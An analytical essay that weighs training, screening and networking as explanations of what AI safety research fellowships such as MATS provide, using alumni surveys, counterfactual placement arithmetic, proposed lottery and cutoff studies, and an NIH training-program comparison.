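On the view that fellowships train researchers, they teach skills that are hard to learn from reading, such as choosing the next experiment and knowing when to distrust a result. In twelve weeks of full-time work, a fellow gets about 480 hours of practice, with comments from an expert every week. A beginner working alone could work for a month on an experiment that a mentor would have advised against in five minutes. One respondent to MATS's 2024 alumni survey said the most valuable part was quickly absorbing how experienced researchers saw the field. The respondent's understanding of how language models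 work came from conversations with those researchers.

Michael Spence, another economist, showed in 1973 that education could raise people's pay even if it taught them nothing. Suppose an able researcher on a one-year contract is worth $200,000 to an employer and a weaker one $100,000, but the employer can't tell them apart. A demanding course costs the able person $60,000 in time and effort. It costs the weaker person $120,000, because they find it harder. If employers pay people who finish the course an extra $100,000, only the able have a reason to take it, so employers are right to pay them more. A signal like this works when:

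cost to able people < extra pay < cost to everyone else

Fellowships also fit this theory well. Most fellows arrive with years of relevant study, and three months can add only a limited amount to that. But a mentor can learn a lot about a fellow in that time, and employers told MATS in late 2025 that they value such first-hand knowledge more than interviews or even publications. A fellow who finishes a paper is signaling, while a program that tests applicants is screening them, but both reveal ability without adding to it.

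Fellowships could also be useful mainly for the contacts they provide. A fellow might learn who is hiring and who needs a collaborator without becoming more skilled or gaining new proof of skill. The median fellow from summer 2023 met six potential collaborators. One respondent to the 2024 survey got a desk at the LISA office through MATS, and through LISA made friends at several organizations who pass on information.

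The accounts make different predictions:

| | Training | Screening | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows' results on a skill test | Improve more than those of similar people who missed out | Improve no more than theirs | Improve no more than theirs |
| A fellow who can't tell employers about the program | Still benefits | Gains almost nothing | Still benefits |
| A four-week program | Much less useful | Nearly as useful, if four weeks is enough to judge someone | Nearly as useful, if fellows meet as many people |
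| The advantage several years later | Lasts | Fades as employers see the fellow's own work | Lasts if the people stay in touch |

These explanations may all be partly right, and they are hard to separate in any one case. A fellow who learns a lot gets a better reference, and the mentor who writes it is also a contact.

### What an 80 percent placement rate leaves out

Suppose 100 people complete a fellowship and 80 of them go on to work in AI safety. The program can truthfully advertise a placement rate of 80 percent. But if 60 of the 100 would have entered the field anyway, the program added 20 people to it.

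The 60 is invented, and no program knows the real number. Changing it changes the program's value enormously, while the advertised rate stays the same. The last column uses the $35,000 that Ryan Kidd asked donors to pay for each additional MATS fellow in summer 2025:

| Fellows who entered the field | Would have entered anyway | Added by the program | Cost per person added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 50 | $70,000 |
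| 80 | 60 | 20 | $175,000 |
| 80 | 78 | 2 | $1,750,000 |

A program with a lower rate can add more people to the field. If 50 of its 100 fellows enter it but only 10 would have done so otherwise, the program has added 40 people, twice as many as in the original example. This is why CHERI took some newcomers in 2022, even though that made its fellows' later careers less predictable.

The figure of 20 also doesn't show how the program added those people. Perhaps eight learned enough to pass a work test, seven were already good enough but needed a reference, and five met their future employer through the program. Any other split of the 20 would produce the same 80 percent.

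Counting people also leaves out how soon they start. If the 60 who would have entered anyway start six months sooner, the field gains 30 years of work, half of what it would gain from the 20 additional people if each stayed for three years. MATS's organizers say the program's main purpose is to get talented people into the field faster, so this benefit may be a large part of what the program provides.

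But the 20 may have taken jobs that other people would have done. If employers would have filled 15 of those posts with equally good candidates, the field gained only five researchers. Fellows seem to far outnumber new research jobs, so this could be a serious problem. To measure it, someone would have to ask employers who their second choice was and how much worse they expected that person to be.

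### What fellows say helped them

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked its alumni how the program had helped them:

| How MATS helped | Times named |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Strengthened resume | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

These numbers come from the unsigned website that also analyzes MATS admissions. According to its written summary, alumni named skill less often than connections and credentials, but skill ranks first in its table. The survey's 123 respondents were self-selected, and the site's breakdown by cohort covers 106 of them. Of those, 86 came from the three most recent cohorts, so many had little experience yet of what employers valued.

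Alumni mentioned skill only two more times than a stronger resume, too small a difference to be meaningful in a sample this size. The order also depends on how MATS divided the options. A resume and a reference are both evidence for employers, and together alumni named them 51 times, though some people may have named both. If a reference counts as a contact instead, contacts have 45 mentions. The survey is therefore good evidence that more than one of the accounts is true, but it can't reliably establish which matters most.

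Fellows are also badly placed to judge whether training or screening got them hired. They can tell they have learned something, but they rarely see their references or hear why an employer chose them. Most people would also prefer to think they got a job through skill. In the 2024 survey, too, more alumni credited skills than credentials for their progress in hiring. One said that the "skills I built and workshop paper I produced" led directly to a job, which fits the training and screening accounts equally well.

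Thirty percent of the 2024 respondents said they would have taken part in MATS without a stipend. People with that much commitment would probably have kept looking for a way into the field, so some of MATS's success must come from whom it admits. But they presumably also expected to gain a lot from MATS, and their answer doesn't show whether they expected skills, a credential or the company of other researchers.

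### Ratings before and after

MATS fellows in winter 2023–24 rated their own abilities 1.3 to 1.9 points higher on a 10-point scale at the end of the program than at the start. There was no comparison group, so fellows might have made some of the same gain by working on the subject for ten weeks elsewhere. Fellows in the 2022 summer programs thought they had gained only slightly more research skill than they would have in an ordinary academic internship, which only modestly supports the view that fellowships train researchers.

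Mentors would be better judges, but no program seems to have published mentors' ratings of the same fellows before and after the fellowship. MATS mentors that winter rated their fellows only once, halfway through, at about 7 out of 10 for each ability. A second rating at the end would have helped only a little, because such ratings mostly reflect one overall impression of the fellow and could rise just because the mentor had come to like them.

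There is better evidence that mentors learn about fellows. FHI's mentors changed their minds about nine fellows within six weeks. Some of those fellows may have improved, but a mentor who spends an hour a week or less with a fellow is more likely to discover ability the fellow already had than to develop it.

Some employers interviewed by MATS mainly wanted screening. They favored four-week trials, which could assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Others wanted programs to teach more, including how to work in a large shared codebase and, for policy roles, how government agencies and Congress operate. They thought research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and decide what to do first, was perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to develop. These requests suggest that fellowships may not yet teach such skills well.

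### Why screening can be worth paying for

A program that taught nothing could still help employers by screening fellows. Suppose 40 of 100 fellows could do good research without close supervision. Their mentors recommend 32 of those 40, and mistakenly recommend 12 of the other 60. An employer who hired ten of the 100 at random would get about six who need close supervision. Hiring ten of the 44 recommended fellows instead would reduce that to about three, which would save senior researchers a lot of time.

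The benefit depends on honest mentors. If they recommended all 100 fellows, the employer would be back to 40 percent. Employers already discount academic references for this reason. Some suggested a standard form on which mentors would assess a fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would make fellows easier to compare and make it slightly harder for mentors to praise everyone.

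Recommendations matter most to people without credentials that employers recognize. A software engineer with no doctorate, or a graduate of an unfamiliar university, may have no other way to show that they can do research. The fellowship gives employers a reason to consider them. But in the example, eight able fellows did not get a recommendation, and employers may now trust them less than if they had never taken part. Applicants who never got into a program could also lose employers' trust once employers start to expect a fellowship.

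Fellows also find out whether the work suits them. Lennart Heim treated his summer at SERI as such a trial, and it led to a career. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey would probably not have gone into technical research without the program, and was unsure whether this was a good thing. Another came away feeling out of place in the field, but wondered whether that was useful to learn. Someone who leaves after three months because they dislike research has made a good decision and saved themselves years of a doctorate, but they count as a failure in an employment rate.

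### Who bears the cost

Becker's theory helps explain why employers pay for so little of this training. He distinguished skills useful only at one firm from skills useful everywhere. A firm has little reason to pay for the general kind, because a competitor can hire the person away. Research skill is mostly general, and a published paper or a trusted reference is also useful at other firms. Donors therefore pay for most of the independent programs, and mentors give their time. Anthropic is an exception, but it gets the first chance to hire its fellows, and they work on questions its researchers want answered.

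Selection also takes up applicants' time. Pivotal's organizers estimate in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* that most people need two to four hours to apply. At an acceptance rate of 3.5 percent, there are about 29 applications for each place, so applicants together spend about 57 to 114 hours per place, nearly all of it on unsuccessful applications.

Organizations repeat much of each other's selection work. A commenter on *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* pointed out that they often look for very similar skills, and that running a full selection process each time is a lot of work for them and for applicants. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, by an applicant who received many rejections, notes that each rejection took a reviewer's time, sometimes a lot of it. The letters often said the program was impressed, and the applicant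 suggested that programs back this up by providing references for promising people they reject.

Programs already have the information needed for this, so it would take them little extra work. It would also make the screening useful to more people, since now a strong applicant who narrowly misses a place usually gains nothing from having applied.

Spence's theory also explains how signaling can waste effort. If every applicant spends another ten hours polishing an application, the program may choose the same people as before. Those hours also give applicants little practice at research. An author's note in *Stop applying and get to work* states a preference for collaborators who have spent a few months trying to build useful things, even if the projects failed, over people who have spent that time on applications.

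### Studies that would separate the accounts

The cheapest study would follow applicants who narrowly got in and applicants who narrowly missed out. If a program can barely tell them apart, differences in their later careers are probably due to the program. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design when a score decides who gets in. The estimated effect is the jump in outcomes at the cut:

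effect at the cut = average outcome just above it − average outcome just below it

It is reasonable to treat people just above and below the cutoff as equals. When a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior AI safety researchers, individual ratings often changed by more than one point out of ten. One of the two strongest had at first seemed below average.

MATS could use its records for such a study without changing the program. A researcher could look up who was working in AI safety 18 months after each decision, mostly from public profiles, which would avoid the low response rates of surveys. Applicants gave their information for a different purpose, so MATS might need their consent. It should also publish its definition of success beforehand, because a program could otherwise try several definitions or publish only a flattering result. Whoever classifies the jobs should not know which applicants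 had been fellows.

The final selection cutoff is the right one to study. In summer 2026, MATS also used a score to decide which applications reached mentors, but applicants just above that cutoff still had only a small chance of a place. If that chance was 10 percent, and a place made someone 20 percentage points more likely to enter the field, applicants just above the cutoff would be only 2 points more likely to enter it than those just below, a difference too small for any study of this size to detect.

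One cohort is too small to measure a fellowship's effect, even by comparing applicants just above and below the final cut. Suppose MATS compared the 30 people who only just received offers with the 30 who came closest to receiving one, and found that 80 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second had entered the field. The margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 23 points, so the true effect could be zero. With 300 people in each group, the margin would be about 7 points. Programs would therefore have to combine several cohorts or share data.

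Many people who narrowly miss a place at MATS go to LASR Labs, Astra or another fellowship, or get into MATS later. Comparing them with people who narrowly got in would therefore show how much better MATS is than the next option, and that difference could be very small even if fellowships in general do a lot of good. A study of the effect of fellowships in general would need to include people who did not get into any of them.

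Another objection, from some organizers, is that a few exceptional fellows account for most of a program's value, and a study of people near the cut would miss them. That is true, but exceptional people are the most likely to succeed without help. A donor deciding whether to pay for ten more places needs to know about the people near the cut, because they would fill those places.

Random admission would give a clearer answer. A mentor with one place left could name two applicants they would be equally happy to supervise, and the program could pick one at random. If 60 mentors did this in each of three cohorts, 180 applicants would be admitted and 180 turned away, enough to measure an effect of 20 percentage points to within about 9.

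MATS has reasons to hesitate over a lottery. Its mentors are volunteers who are particular about whom they supervise, and MATS doesn't want to lose the best ones. Results would take at least 6 to 18 months, and some people in the field think there is little time left before AI becomes far more capable. A lottery could also seem unfair to the losers. But drawing lots between two applicants a mentor already wants would not force anyone on that mentor. MATS's own analysis calls selection from applications "fundamentally noisy", so MATS would probably lose very little by using a lottery for the last place. Drawing lots would also be more honest than pretending to know which applicant was better.

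A lottery alone would measure the program's whole effect without explaining it. Two additions would help with that:

- The program could give half of the losers, chosen at random, a letter confirming that a mentor had wanted them. If the letter improved their careers nearly as much as a place did, admission itself would be the valuable part.
- Winners and losers could take a skill test at the start and another version three months later, with graders who did not know which group they were in. If the winners improved more, they had learned something from the program.

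MATS already gives many applicants a coding test and a test of research judgment, which it could build on. Applicants who were not selected would have to be paid to take a second test, or too few would take it. A finding of no improvement would be hard to interpret, because a short test might not measure what mentors teach.

None of the main programs has published a study of this kind, or even a simple comparison of its fellows with rejected applicants. Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail but keeps the results private. ML4Good, which runs short training camps, plans to follow up with applicants rejected from its next cohort. Programs usually have few staff and little experience of evaluation. That is a fair excuse for a new program but a weaker one for MATS, which has analyzed its admissions in 31 different ways.

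### A comparison from medicine

The closest completed study is about doctors. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) followed 3,075 men who applied between 1965 and 1975 to a training program at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency. The program brought recent medical graduates to the NIH campus for two to three years of research under its scientists.

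The program also counted as military service. During the Vietnam War, many doctors who would otherwise have had little interest in research applied as a way to avoid the draft. By rough estimates, the share of eligible graduates who applied rose from around 20 percent in 1963 to nearly 80 percent in 1971. After the draft ended, NIH could not fill the program's places.

Everyone in the study had passed a first selection and been interviewed. Azoulay and colleagues compared those who attended the NIH program with similar applicants whom NIH had turned down, adjusting for differences in their records. Those who attended were twice as likely to take a research-focused job after their training, and much less likely to leave research later for ordinary medical practice. Their odds of reaching the top of the profession, for example by winning a Nobel Prize or joining the National Academy of Sciences,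 were more than 75 percent higher. Anthony Fauci, who later led the government's infectious disease institute, thought that without the program he would probably have been treating patients in New York.

A prestigious credential and good contacts could explain some of this success. They are less able to explain why the doctors kept working in the style they had learned at NIH, moving back and forth between patients and the laboratory, because a credential can get someone a job without changing how they do it. This is the best evidence here that fellowships train researchers.

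The effect of an AI safety fellowship is probably much smaller than that of the NIH program, which lasted about ten times as long and offered evening courses in basic science. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen, who worked at NIH, thought it important that trainees choose their own problems, whereas many AI safety fellows take a project from their mentor. The military draft also brought in people who had not planned on research, while most MATS applicants already want to do it. NIH did not choose trainees at random, so its interviewers may have seen promise in some applicants that the records don't show.

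### What AI agents change

AI agents can now do much of the routine work that junior researchers used to practice on. Some teams at frontier labs told MATS in late 2025 that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards having agents build entire features on their own. Senior engineers got far more out of these tools than junior ones, who often built on badly designed code until somebody had to rewrite it.

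AI agents make judgment more valuable but possibly harder to acquire. People have usually learned to recognize bad code and misleading results by producing some themselves and finding out what went wrong. A fellow who leaves that work to an agent can finish a project without learning to recognize either.

Agents could also make a short program more educational. If each experiment takes two weeks to set up and run, a fellow can try six in a twelve-week program. If an agent cuts that to two working days, the fellow can try 30, and discuss with a mentor why they chose each one and what they expected to find. The fellow would get much more practice at choosing experiments, the skill that employers say is scarce. But this would work only if the fellow checked the agent's results and the mentor had time to discuss more than a few of the experiments.

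A more immediate problem for the screening account is that a finished paper is now weaker evidence of a fellow's ability. It used to show that the fellow could write the code, run the experiments and explain the results, but now an agent may have done most of that. MATS has already had a similar problem in admissions, where applicants who misused AI on a test scored as well as the best honest ones.

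Employers will probably rely even more on mentors, who can see which ideas came from the fellow and whether the fellow caught the agent's mistakes. Of the four qualities on the form that employers suggested, speed is now the least useful measure of a fellow, because so much of it comes from the agent. Independence and research taste are more useful, but they take the longest to judge. Employers already found three months too short to tell whether someone could work independently, so the extension may now give them better evidence than the original project.
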